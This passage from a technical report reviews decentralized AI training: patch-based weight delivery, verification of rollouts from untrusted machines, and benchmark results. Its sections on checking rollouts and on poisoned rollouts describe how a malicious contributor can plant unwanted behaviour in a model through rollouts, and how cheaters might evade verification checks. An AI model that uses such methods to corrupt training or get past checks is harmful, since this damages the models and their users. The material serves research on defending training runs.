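| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3 minutes | 31 minutes | 2 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 32 billion | 62 GB | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 8 seconds | 83 seconds |
| 106 billion | 212 GB | 48 minutes | 7.9 hours | 29 seconds | 4.7 minutes |
| 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 5.1 hours | 2.1 days | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |

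INTELLECT-2 sent full copies, so its row is an estimate. Its trainer made eight updates between releases, which gives weights more time to change. Miahi and Belilovsky found that up to 2% of the weights changed over eight updates at a learning rate of 3 × 10^-6. But INTELLECT-2's learning rate was ten times lower, so eight typical updates in the same direction would move a weight less than a single update did in their experiments. A patch one hundredth the size of a full copy is therefore a reasonable guess. If the patch were only 79 times smaller than a full copy, it would take 105 seconds to transfer at 60 megabits per second, still a small part of a 22-minute step.

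A new worker still has to download the whole model once, which takes 2.3 hours on the slow connection. After that, it needs every patch in order, because each one builds on the version before it. Ruan and colleagues let a worker that has dropped out catch up by applying the patches it missed. With their 8-billion-parameter model, each patch was 202 MB and the full weights were 15.6 GB, so catching up this way takes less data than downloading the model again until a worker has missed about 77 versions.

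### Tests on real connections

The test closest to a permissionless run was on grail, a decentralized reinforcement learning platform that uses PULSE. Miahi and Belilovsky trained two 7-billion-parameter models there, one on math and one on programming, with three runs each. They used a single Nvidia B200 chip for training, while anonymous volunteers generated the rollouts over the public internet on undisclosed hardware. Connections between the volunteers and the trainer ran at about 400 megabits per second. At that speed, a full copy of the weights would have taken nearly five minutes to send, compared with about two seconds for the patches, which averaged 108 MB. Every reconstructed copy passed its checksum, and accuracy rose by about 50 percentage points on both tasks.

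The platform sent out new weights roughly every six minutes. Each update was 108 MB, so the transfers averaged 2.4 megabits per second, less than a high-definition video stream usually needs. A worker's network traffic would therefore reveal little about what it was doing. Proposed limits on chip bandwidth would also have to be very low to interfere with this kind of transfer.

Ruan and colleagues ran their system, AuroraRL, over real links between cloud data centers, with the trainer in the United States and the workers in Canada. The links carried 0.5 to 1 gigabit per second. A list of the changes to an 8-billion-parameter model took up 414 MB. Storing the distances between changed weights instead of their positions cut this to 202 MB, which took 4.7 seconds to send. Splitting the patch across parallel connections cut the time to 2.9 seconds. For models with 4 to 14 billion parameters,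 AuroraRL generated 2.4 to 9.5 times as many tokens per second as a version that sent full copies of the weights, with the biggest gains for the biggest model.

Distance mattered much less with patches than with full copies. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with four workers, first all in Canada and then spread across Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland. Spreading them out cut throughput by 13.7% with patches and by 83% with full copies, because with full copies every step had to wait for the slowest connection. AuroraRL was within 9% of an ideal run at a single site, but the team partly calculated that comparison by replacing the delivery times in its own measurements with those of a fast internal network.

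Faster delivery can also improve the model, because workers use newer weights. After 800 steps, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with patches and a delay of at most one step scored 72.7% on the AIME 2024 math competition. Versions trained with full copies and allowed delays of two and four steps scored 67.4% and 63.0%.

AuroraRL sends the difference between the old and new value of each weight, and the worker adds it to its own copy. Ruan and colleagues say this reproduces the trainer's weights exactly, but Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) disagree in *NeMo-DCR*. Adding a rounded difference to a rounded number can give a slightly wrong result, and since each patch builds on the last, an error would persist in later versions. AuroraRL's scores matched those of a run that sent full copies of the weights with the same one-step delay, so any errors had little effect there.

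NeMo-DCR, developed largely by Nvidia researchers, is for much larger models. Sending a full copy of a trillion-parameter model between two Amazon cloud regions took 87.5 minutes, not counting the time to save and load it. In six open models training on software tasks, only 0.6 to 1.2% of the weights changed per step. For most of these changes, NeMo-DCR sends a mask that marks which bits to flip. Masks compress better than new values, making the patch 38 to 40% smaller, but a worker that applies the same mask twice gets the old weight back. After an interrupted delivery, the system therefore sends the new values, which can safely be applied twice.

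Jiang and colleagues tested it on models of 30 billion to a trillion parameters and made the task harder by assuming that 3 or 5% of the weights changed. Updates still arrived 12 to 40 times faster than full copies. They estimate that faster updates would make a training step for Kimi K2, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, only 1.4 to 1.5 times faster, because generating the rollouts takes most of the time. Their test shows that even trillion-parameter models can be updated between distant sites, but those sites were professional data centers under one operator.

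At least one company, Cursor, already trains this way. Hu and colleagues report that its workers rebuild each new version of Composer 2, another trillion-parameter model, from a chain of changes kept in ordinary cloud storage.

### Passing full copies from worker to worker

ECHO-2, by Song and colleagues, sends full copies of the weights but takes some of the load off the trainer by arranging the workers in chains. The trainer sends the weights to the first worker in each chain, and each worker forwards every chunk to the next as soon as it arrives. The number of chains is about the trainer's upload speed divided by the speed of a single worker's connection.

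Suppose a trainer with a 10-gigabit connection must send 62 GB to 100 workers, each with a 500-megabit connection. Sending 100 separate copies would take at least 83 minutes. With 20 chains of five workers, the trainer sends only 20 copies, and all 100 workers have the weights after about 17 minutes, plus a short delay for each link in the chain. A slow worker delays every worker behind it, so the system monitors worker speeds and rebuilds the chain when a worker falls behind.

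Each worker still has to download all 62 GB, and most have to upload it again, which is a problem on home connections with slow uploads. Chains also put contributors in direct contact with each other, which Prime Intellect wanted to avoid. Chains are more useful when combined with patches. AuroraRL does something similar. It sends each patch once per region, and one worker there passes it on to the others. On a link between Canada and Australia, this raised throughput by 4 to 14%.

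### Tests inside one cluster

Two other systems have so far shown their gains only inside a single cluster. Hu and colleagues divided 128 H100 chips equally between training and rollouts for a 106-billion-parameter model. With the cluster's fast network switched off, sending a full copy of the weights to the rollout chips took 45.6 seconds, and sending a patch took 2.26 seconds. Each eight-chip machine still had about 180 gigabits per second available, some 300 times the average speed in INTELLECT-2, so the experiment is good evidence that patches work for a model of that size, but not that they work over the internet. For a 671-billion-parameter model, the team projected, but did not measure, a drop in transfer time from nearly five minutes to about 10.5 seconds.

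The other system handles a case where patches barely help. Developers often save memory by freezing a model and training a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. An adapter is tiny compared with the model, but a much larger share of its weights changes between updates. *Efficient LoRA Synchronization for Distributed On-Policy Post-Training* (Li, Ju and Voigt, 2026) found that about 61% of an adapter's values changed between updates, so a patch saved only 16%.

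A method called HiLo sends the gradient instead of the new weights. The trainer compresses the gradient heavily, keeping its most important directions and carrying the rest over to the next update. The trainer and the workers then apply the same compressed gradient with the same optimizer, so their adapters stay identical. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this reduced each delivery from 139.5 MB to 2.3 MB. On a logic task, the model solved 81.6% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 83.2% when the trainer sent full copies of the weights.

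Li and colleagues measured speed inside a cluster with artificially slowed connections, using one training chip and eight workers. At 62.5 megabits per second per worker, each update took 8.1 seconds instead of 17.9 when workers could be one version behind. With no limit on the network, HiLo was slightly slower than sending the full adapter. The slowed links did not reproduce the lost data and irregular delays of the internet. The experiments also did not use GRPO alone, since a larger model guided the smaller one's training, sometimes in combination with rewards.

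HiLo would be harder than patches to use with strangers' computers. The copies stay identical only if every machine does the same calculation in exactly the same way, and the team tested this only on chips of the same type running the same software. Patches avoid this problem because workers just copy the values.

| System | What the trainer sends | Largest model tested | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
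| PULSE (Miahi and Belilovsky) | Changed values | 7 billion | Public internet, about 400 Mb/s | 14 GB reduced to 108 MB |
| AuroraRL (Ruan and colleagues) | Differences | 14 billion | Links between cloud sites, 0.5–1 Gb/s | 2.4–9.5 times the throughput |
| NeMo-DCR (Jiang and colleagues) | Bit masks and changed values | 1 trillion | Amazon cloud storage | Updates 12–40 times faster |
| SparseRL-Sync (Hu and colleagues) | Changed values | 106 billion | One cluster, fast network off | 45.6 seconds reduced to 2.26 |
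| HiLo (Li and colleagues) | Compressed gradients | 1.7 billion, adapter only | One cluster, slowed links | Updates up to 2.2 times faster |

None of these tests combined a large model with strangers' machines. PULSE came closest to an open run, but its model was less than a quarter of INTELLECT-2's size. Still, there is no obvious reason patches would fail at 32 billion parameters, because the share of weights that change is at least as low in the largest models and the transfer is an ordinary download. For larger models, contributors are likely to be limited mainly by the memory needed to hold the weights rather than the connection needed to update them.

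### Several trainers at once

Spreading the trainer itself across several sites is harder. The sites have to combine their updates, and nearly every weight has a nonzero gradient, so they can't send just a short list of changes.

DiLoCo, which lets pretraining sites synchronize less often, can help here too. Each trainer starts from the same weights, makes several updates on its own, and subtracts its new weights from the starting ones. The trainers then average these differences and use the result to update the shared weights. For reinforcement learning, Miahi and Belilovsky's trainers made only eight updates between synchronizations for three models and four for another. The rollout workers received new weights only after the trainers had combined their results, so longer intervals would have made the rollouts too old.

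Their extension, PULSELoCo, applies the rounding test to these differences. Each trainer sends only the entries large enough to change a weight's 16-bit value. It saves the rest and adds them to its next difference, so small changes can build up until they are large enough to send. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the data each trainer sends per round from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB. With four trainers and models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, PULSELoCo reached about the same final accuracy as DiLoCo, although it sometimes learned more slowly at first.

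The four trainers were chips in one machine, and Miahi and Belilovsky measured the size of the data but did not send it over a slow network. At 400 megabits per second, 1.77 GB would take 35 seconds to upload, and each trainer would also have to download the combined result. They estimate that trainers would need about 2.6 gigabits per second to keep their chips busy 90% of the time, compared with 0.2 for sending patches to a rollout worker.

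Trainers also need much more memory than rollout workers. A trainer stores 12 bytes per weight, 4 for the master weight and 8 for Adam's two running averages, while a rollout worker needs only 2. For a model the size of INTELLECT-2, a trainer needs roughly 370 GB before counting gradients, compared with 62 GB for a rollout worker. Jaghouar and colleagues suggested that future runs might use about ten times more compute with DiLoCo, which trains several copies of a model in parallel and merges them. PULSELoCo makes this more practical for a few well-connected sites, but household machines are much better suited to generating rollouts.

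## Checking rollouts from machines nobody trusts

A trainer that accepts rollouts from strangers receives only the files they upload. Paid contributors can cut their costs by running a smaller or compressed model, ending rollouts early or choosing easy problems. They can also claim rewards for wrong answers. Someone who wants to damage the model could upload text that earns a high reward but reinforces bad behavior. INTELLECT-2 had checks against most of these problems. The most important was TOPLOC, which tests whether a contributor ran the right model.

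### Comparing hidden states

Honest machines often generate different text from the same model and prompt, so a rollout can't be checked reliably by generating it again and comparing the two. Chips add numbers in varying order, and the order slightly changes the rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose its most likely token. Mathematical proofs of correct computation are far too slow. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) calculates that one such method would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

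TOPLOC compares intermediate results instead, and tolerates small differences:

1. While the worker generates a rollout, it records the model's last hidden state at every 32nd token. This is the list of numbers from which the model works out the next token. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has 4,096 entries.
2. The worker keeps only the 128 largest entries and their positions, because rounding differences mostly affect small entries.
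3. It finds a polynomial that passes through these 128 points and saves the coefficients, which take up less space than the points. Each record takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 KB for the full hidden states of 32 tokens.
4. It uploads the records with the rollout.
5. A trusted validator feeds the finished text through the correct model in a single pass, which produces all the hidden states together.
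6. For each record, the validator finds its own 128 largest entries and compares them with the values from the worker's polynomial.

In a BF16 number, the exponent gives the power-of-two range and the mantissa gives the step within it. The validator rejects a record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also rejects a record if the mantissas of the numbers with matching exponents differ by more than 10 steps on average or 8 at the median.

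Ong and colleagues found a wide gap between honest and altered runs:

| Difference between worker and validator | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Graphics cards only | At most 20 |
| Software for one part of the model | At most 28 |
| Altered prompt | At least 67 |
| Another model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC made no mistakes in these tests, but smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues warn that 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model give similar results, and that validators may be able to tell them apart reliably only when they have the same setup as the worker. Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's single set of thresholds fails to detect this kind of compression. The records contain more information than the thresholds use. A classifier that Karvonen and colleagues trained on the records recognized 4-bit compression almost perfectly from a few tokens.

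The use of outdated weights may be even harder to detect. Ong and colleagues list slight further training among the changes that are difficult to detect, and a reinforcement learning step leaves about 99% of the rounded weights unchanged. But Miahi and Belilovsky say that a similar check on the grail platform, which records 4 bytes for every token, stops workers from using old versions. An undetected rollout from a policy one step old would probably do little harm, because asynchronous training already tolerates some delay.

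Jaghouar and colleagues found that making the records slows the worker by only about 1%, because its CPU prepares them while the GPU continues generating. The records take up 8 bytes per token, about twice as much space as the text itself.

### Why the validator is faster than the worker

Generation is slow because a worker has to read the weights from memory again for each new token. The validator already has the whole text, so it can check thousands of tokens with one read of the weights. Jaghouar and colleagues say that checking is up to 100 times faster than generating.

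Karvonen and colleagues give a much lower figure, with validation in practice processing three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. The difference probably depends on how many rollouts a worker generates at once, since a worker generating many, like the validator, spreads each read of the weights across many tokens. Validation takes less time than generation but about as many FLOP per token.

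At four times the speed of generation, checking every rollout would take a quarter as much chip time as generating them, all on machines the project has to trust. Prime Intellect therefore checked only a random sample. Contributors could not tell which files the validators would choose, so they had to assume any file might be checked.

### When honesty pays

An example with invented figures shows how checking only a sample of files can be enough to deter cheating. A contributor earns $10 for each accepted file of rollouts. Generating a file costs $6 with the right model and $2 with a smaller one. The project checks some files at random, and a check always exposes the smaller model. A contributor who is caught loses the payment and, in one version of the example, a $50 deposit.

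| Rule | Expected profit, right model | Expected profit, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | $4 | $8 |
| Checks on 10% of files, no deposit | $4 | $7 |
| Checks on 10% of files, $50 deposit | $4 | $2 |

In the last case, using the smaller model earns 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $50 − $2 = $2. Cheating saves $4 per file but risks losing $60, so honest work is more profitable once the project checks more than 4/60, or about 7%, of the files. Without the deposit, the project would have to check more than 40%.

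Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, derive a more general condition for networks in which contributors check one another:

p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S))

Here p is the share of work that the network checks, C is the cost of doing the work honestly, R is the payment, S is the penalty, and r is the share of machines that one group of cheaters controls. The formula assumes that cheating costs nothing. With the figures above, p must exceed 10% if nobody colludes and 12.5% if a group controls a fifth of the machines. INTELLECT-2 used trusted validators, so collusion among contributors could not affect its checks.

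The assumptions about detection and penalties matter a good deal. If a check catches only half of the cheaters, the project needs twice as many checks, so TOPLOC's weakness against subtle compression means more checking. The penalty must also be a real loss to the cheater. INTELLECT-2 penalized and evicted a worker whose file failed, but eviction alone would not deter someone who could easily return under a new address.

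Penalties also deter only people who care about the money. If 10% of files are checked, a saboteur would get an average of nine files accepted before being caught, even if every check worked perfectly.

### The other checks in INTELLECT-2

TOPLOC shows that a text and its hidden states match, but not that the model wrote the text. As Ong and colleagues acknowledge, a worker could generate a rollout with a smaller model, then run the correct model over it once to get matching hidden states. To catch this, the validators checked the probabilities that the correct model assigned to the rollout's tokens. In an honest rollout, most are close to 1, while text from a smaller model produces a second cluster near 0.

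Another check covered how rollouts ended, since shorter ones take less compute to generate. A rollout had to reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker that the model had given a probability above 10%. This rule could reject honest work on other tasks. Fanucci and El Hassani found honest rollouts on instruction-following tasks in which the end marker had a probability below one in a million, so they used a different test.

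The validators also repeated each worker's seeded draw of problems, which exposed anyone who had swapped in easier ones. They checked that the trainer could read the files, so a malformed one would not crash it.

Finally, rewards and other reported numbers had to fall within set bounds. These bounds catch absurd values but not a worker that claims a reward of 1 for a wrong answer. INTELLECT-2's workers scored their own rollouts, and none of the checks Jaghouar and colleagues list rescores the answers. Fanucci and El Hassani fixed this on Reliquary by having the coordinator calculate every reward. That is easy for a math problem with a known answer, but programming tasks require the coordinator to run the code.

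### Checking each choice of token

The probability check on tokens leaves machines some freedom to manipulate their output, because many different texts are plausible under the model. Karvonen and colleagues remove most of this freedom by fixing the random numbers used for sampling in advance.

A language model gives every possible next token a score. Software can sample a token by adding a separate random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each score and taking the token with the highest total. This selects each token with the probability the model assigns it. Two machines with the same random numbers will choose the same token unless small differences in their scores change which token has the highest total.

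Suppose the right model scores "so" at 2.0 and "then" at 1.8, and the random numbers added to them are 0.1 and 0.4. The totals are 2.1 and 2.2, so the model outputs "then". A compressed copy might score the words at 2.1 and 1.75. With the same random numbers, its totals are 2.2 and 2.15, so it outputs "so".

In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, honest machines chose the same token more than 98% of the time. Their method needed only the worker's text to separate a 4-bit model from an honest one almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing only the model's working memory in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method struggled with one 30-billion-parameter model when honest workers used different types of chips, because normal differences between their outputs hid the smallest faults.

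### Gumbel Substitution

In November 2026, Fanucci and El Hassani extended this idea from catching bad rollouts to making imperfect ones safe to train on. Training on another model's text pulls the policy toward that model. Suppose a rollout will reach the right answer whichever token comes next. A worker running a compressed model chooses a certain token 12% of the time, while the trainer's policy would choose it 10% of the time. Since the rollout has a positive score, training on the worker's choices pushes the policy from 10% toward 12%, even though the change doesn't help with the task.

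In symbols, with q for the worker's probabilities, p for the trainer's and ℓ for the trainer's scores, the average push at such a point is proportional to:

Σᵥ (qᵥ − pᵥ) ∇ℓᵥ

The sum runs over all possible tokens v, and ∇ℓᵥ is the change in the weights that would raise token v's score. The push disappears only if the two models give every token the same probability. Earlier corrections needed the worker's own probabilities, which a dishonest worker can misreport.

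Gumbel Substitution doesn't need them. The coordinator fixes the random numbers for every position in a rollout, and the worker uses them to generate its text. The trainer then works out which token its own policy would have chosen with the same numbers. If the choices differ, it leaves the worker's token in the text but trains on its own choice. In the example above, the text would continue with "so", while the trainer would adjust the probability of "then". Because the trainer's choices follow its own probabilities, the pull toward the worker's model averages out to zero, even if the worker used different hardware, a different number format or an older version of the weights.

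Fanucci and El Hassani tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model with deliberately mismatched workers. Training without a correction collapsed after 41 steps in one run and 44 in another, while training with substitution remained stable. Under a realistic mismatch, with workers running an 8-bit version of the model that was a few steps old, uncorrected training did not collapse within 120 steps and reached slightly higher rewards than corrected training (0.82 versus 0.77).

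On Reliquary, the method handled 15.75 billion tokens over 11 days, and the trainer replaced 1.21% of them. The run stayed stable, but it had no matching run without substitution, so the evidence that the method prevents collapse comes from the small model.

Reliquary also uses the comparison to set pay, counting only tokens that match the trainer's choices. This alone does not make honesty the most profitable option. A 4-bit model matched only about 85% of the time, compared with almost 99% for an honest 16-bit one, but it was so much faster that it would have earned 59% more per second on an RTX 3090. Reliquary therefore rejects any rollout that matches less than 90% of the time.

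The worker's text still determines the situations from which the policy learns, so some bias toward the worker's model remains. The worker also has all the random numbers before the rollout starts, and a dishonest contributor could use them to plan the text. Fanucci and El Hassani call this their main open question.

### Exact repetition and checks without the model

Other projects have tried to make exact repetition possible. *EigenAI* (Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) fixes the chip type, software versions and random seed so that two honest machines produce identical text, and a checker only has to compare the two outputs. Random audits and the threat of losing a deposit discourage cheating, much as in the example above. Comparing exact outputs avoids setting thresholds, but checkers need the same type of chip as the worker. That would be awkward for an open run, since contributors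 to Reliquary used everything from gaming cards to the latest data-center chips.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) lets a checker test selected parts of the computation without running the model or owning a graphics chip. With LLaMA 2, the method added 0.97% to the worker's time, and the check took 0.12% as long as generating the text. It was also up to 48% more robust against tailored attacks than the best earlier method that needed a graphics chip. This would help a user with an ordinary computer more than the operator of a training run, whose trainer already has the weights and suitable chips.

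### Poisoned rollouts

Harmful rollouts are a different problem, because a rollout can have the right answer and still teach the model something unwanted. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, a 2026 study, considers ordinary GRPO run by one trusted operator essentially safe from attackers who corrupt human preference ratings, because GRPO doesn't use those ratings. Accepting rollouts from strangers gives attackers another way to poison the training data.

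Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) were the first to test it, in *Hail to the Thief*. In their experiments, four machines trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and learned from one another's rollouts, and one of the four was malicious. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same score, so it reinforces unwanted content next to a right answer as much as the useful reasoning. Depending on the attack's goal, between half and nearly all of the honest machines' answers came to include the unwanted behavior, in some cases within 50 training steps. Another attack more than doubled the length of the answers. The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters.

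Blagoev and colleagues tried two defenses. The one that needed less compute rejected rollouts with tokens that the shared model would be very unlikely to produce, much like INTELLECT-2's probability check, and stopped two of the four attacks. The other used a separate 14-billion-parameter model as a judge. It stopped the same two attacks, and the honest models gradually unlearned the behavior taught by a third. Neither defense stopped the attack that lengthened the answers. Stopping it would need a length limit suited to the task.

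In a separate test, the judge accepted fewer than 4% of the poisoned solutions but also rejected about a quarter of the good ones. Blagoev and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defenses, and they expect that some could get past the judge.

They suggest that fixed random seeds could be a perfect defense if machines can repeat each other's computations exactly. Gumbel Substitution offers part of this protection on mixed hardware, because the trainer ignores each token that a worker inserts in place of the randomly drawn one and excludes rollouts with too many of them. But the inserted text remains as context, and Fanucci and El Hassani don't guarantee detection of a forger who stays within the limits. It is still unclear how well a central trainer's checks would hold up against a determined saboteur at the scale of INTELLECT-2.

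### What a passed check says about the contributor

A rollout that passes a good set of checks is strong evidence that the stated model, or one very close to it, produced the text, but almost no evidence of who owns the machine. TOPLOC has to ignore the small differences between graphics cards to work on all of them, so its records don't identify the hardware. INTELLECT-2 identified its contributors by cryptographic addresses recorded on a shared ledger. On Reliquary, about 77% of the tokens in the first 131 steps came from contributors who had not declared their hardware. A worker's match rate gives a clue to its number format, but the owner's name would have to come from another source, such as a cloud provider's identity checks.

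The checks also don't show what the text is for. Ong and colleagues designed TOPLOC for customers who want to know whether a company is running the model it advertises. A chatbot's answer and a training rollout produce the same kind of record, so an inspector with the weights, the text and the records could confirm which model generated the text, but not whether anyone later used it for training.

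Better checks also give a project less reason of its own to find out who its contributors are. Prime Intellect reports that more than 1,250 graphics chips joined SYNTHETIC-2 within three days, and it relied on an updated version of TOPLOC to check their work.

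## What decentralized runs have achieved

After two weeks of training on contributors' machines, INTELLECT-2 was barely better than its base model, QwQ-32B. Since then, reinforcement learning on such machines has continued with smaller models, while pretraining on them has reached 72 billion parameters. All of these runs are far smaller than those that produced the leading models.

### INTELLECT-2 and its base model

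Jaghouar and colleagues ran two main experiments in those two weeks, one with short reasoning (target lengths of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens) and one with longer reasoning (2,000 to 10,000). In both, the model solved a growing share of its training problems. Its scores on public tests changed much less:

| Test | Subject | INTELLECT-2 | QwQ-32B | Change | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition math | 78.8 | 76.6 | +2.2 | 78.6 |
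| AIME 2025 | Competition math | 64.9 | 64.8 | +0.1 | 65.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 67.8 | 66.1 | +1.7 | 64.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 66.8 | 66.3 | +0.5 | 71.6 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 81.5 | 83.4 | −1.9 | 82.7 |

INTELLECT-2 did about as well in math as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and is 21 times its size, but QwQ-32B had already come close. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the drop on IFEval to training only on math and programming. INTELLECT-2 also didn't learn to follow a requested thinking length because the runs were too short, so the team tested it only at the longest setting.

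The gains in math are too small to distinguish from chance. Each AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, more than the improvement on AIME 2024. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine small reasoning models 20 times each and found that scores typically varied by 5 to 15 points between runs. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Even with ten runs per model and a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, as large as the gain.

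Kryś and colleagues write that INTELLECT-2 seems to perform worse than its base model, citing an independent comparison by Hochlehnert's team. That team's paper appeared a month before INTELLECT-2, so the comparison presumably comes from a later update. Kryś and colleagues give no scores and say it is unclear whether the cause is decentralization or a more general weakness of reinforcement learning.

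Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) offers another explanation, that QwQ-32B had already had so much reinforcement learning that little general improvement was left to find. Retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues support this. Of several models that other teams had made by applying reinforcement learning to a small reasoning model, only DeepScaleR showed solid gains across the tests. Models that started from plain pretrained weights improved far more. Open Reasoner Zero, for example, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on 500 math problems from 64.6 to 83.9. Small gains are therefore common when a model can already reason, wherever the training happens. Only a matching run in one data center could show whether decentralization reduced INTELLECT-2's gains.

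INTELLECT-2 was also a small run. Two weeks of uninterrupted 22-minute steps would make about 900 steps. At a generous 10,000 tokens per rollout, each step trained on 41 million tokens, which takes about 8 × 10^18 FLOP. The workers used another 4.5 times that amount, so the whole run took roughly 4 × 10^22 FLOP, and probably less. Epoch AI says more than 800 machines took part. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors by name or online handle, and at least one handle matches a team member's name.

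### Reinforcement learning since INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-3, which Prime Intellect released in late 2025, was much stronger, but the company trained it on up to 512 Nvidia H200 chips in a centralized cluster. Senghaas and colleagues started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and trained it first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8% on AIME 2024, 88.0% on AIME 2025 and 69.3% on a newer version of LiveCodeBench, where it beat Z.ai's own finished version of the same model by 8%.

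The comparison with Z.ai's version is the most informative, since both companies started from the same pretrained weights. It suggests that Prime Intellect's training method was competitive. The improvement over INTELLECT-2's 64.9% on AIME 2025 is weak evidence about the effect of centralization, because INTELLECT-3 is more than three times as large and started from a different model. Epoch AI thinks the run's success prepares the way for larger decentralized ones. That may be true of the software, but the run did not test whether strangers' machines could handle a 212 GB model or the thousands of sandboxes its training tasks needed.

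Later reinforcement learning runs on outside machines include grail's, with models of 7 billion parameters, and Reliquary's, with 9 billion. Gensyn, a startup, runs RL Swarm, in which each participant has a separate local model. According to *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, these models answer questions, criticize one another's answers and revise their own. Because the models are separate, RL Swarm can grow to many participants without training a large model.

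The later projects improved the checks and the delivery of weights, but none of their runs is as large as INTELLECT-2. In December 2025, Epoch AI still called INTELLECT-2 the biggest decentralized reinforcement learning run. Reliquary's model is less than a third the size of INTELLECT-2's. Generating and training on Reliquary's 15.75 billion tokens took about 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/35 of the estimate for INTELLECT-2.

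### Pretraining on outside machines

Decentralized projects have put more computing into pretraining than into reinforcement learning, although pretraining suits scattered machines less well. In 2024, Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. This took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The run used up to 14 groups of machines with 112 H100 chips between them, and all the groups needed approval in advance. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) acknowledges that the model lagged behind the best models of the time, which had trained on about ten times as much text.

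The largest run open to anyone, Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. As in DiLoCo, each participant, or peer, trained alone between exchanges, in this case for 30 steps. It then divided the changes in its weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest in each block, each rounded to 2 bits. Recording the position of each value took another 12 bits, so a block needed 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. For the whole model, a peer uploaded about 2 GB per exchange instead of 288 GB. The peer carried most of the unsent changes over to the next exchange.

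Because anyone could join, a validator had to decide whose changes to use. It applied a peer's changes to the model and measured whether its predictions improved on a small sample of text. Each peer was assigned its own text to train on, and a peer whose changes helped more on random text than on its assigned text received a negative score. This made it harder to copy other peers' work. The validator also reduced unusually large changes so that no single peer could dominate an update.

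Lidin and colleagues tested the finished model against two earlier decentralized ones and two from ordinary data centers, LLM360's K2 and Meta's Llama 2:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU (general knowledge) | ARC-Challenge (science) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
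| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B performs far better than the earlier decentralized models and about as well as Llama 2, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models differ in data and training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decentralization. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, so the project was still years behind the leading developers when it matched that model in 2026.

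Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run, but Lidin and colleagues expected each peer to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which means a data-center server. Each peer processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 393,000 tokens, so the main phase of 1.09 trillion tokens would have taken one peer about 2.8 million steps. The run lasted more than 110,000 steps, which suggests that at most about 25 peers took part on average, with some 200 chips between them. At one point participation fell, and the team had to extend the training schedule to reach its target.

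Pluralis Research instead designed its system for household machines. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, helped pretrain Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, over 40 days. Agora splits the model into seven stages, and each machine holds only one. A batch of text passes through one machine per stage and back again, and the system compresses the data sent between stages about a hundredfold. If a machine disappears, the batch takes another route. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Pluralis still hosted the service that admitted new machines and assigned them to stages.

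Agora processed about 170,000 tokens a second, or 4.2 for every trillion FLOP per second of its machines' combined capacity. Its throughput per unit of capacity was 63% of what a centralized set of H100s achieves. The two throughput figures imply a combined capacity of about 4 × 10^16 FLOP per second, roughly the theoretical speed of 40 H100s. Only about 22% of this capacity went into useful training arithmetic. The whole run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half as much as INTELLECT-1.

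The table compares the runs. The compute figures are estimates from model size and token counts.

| Run | Published | Type | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Who supplied the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | Pretraining | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved partners |
| INTELLECT-2 | May 2025 | Reinforcement learning | 32 billion | Up to about 4 × 10^22 | Anyone, plus a central trainer |
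| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | Pretraining | 72 billion | 5 × 10^23 | Anyone with eight B200s |
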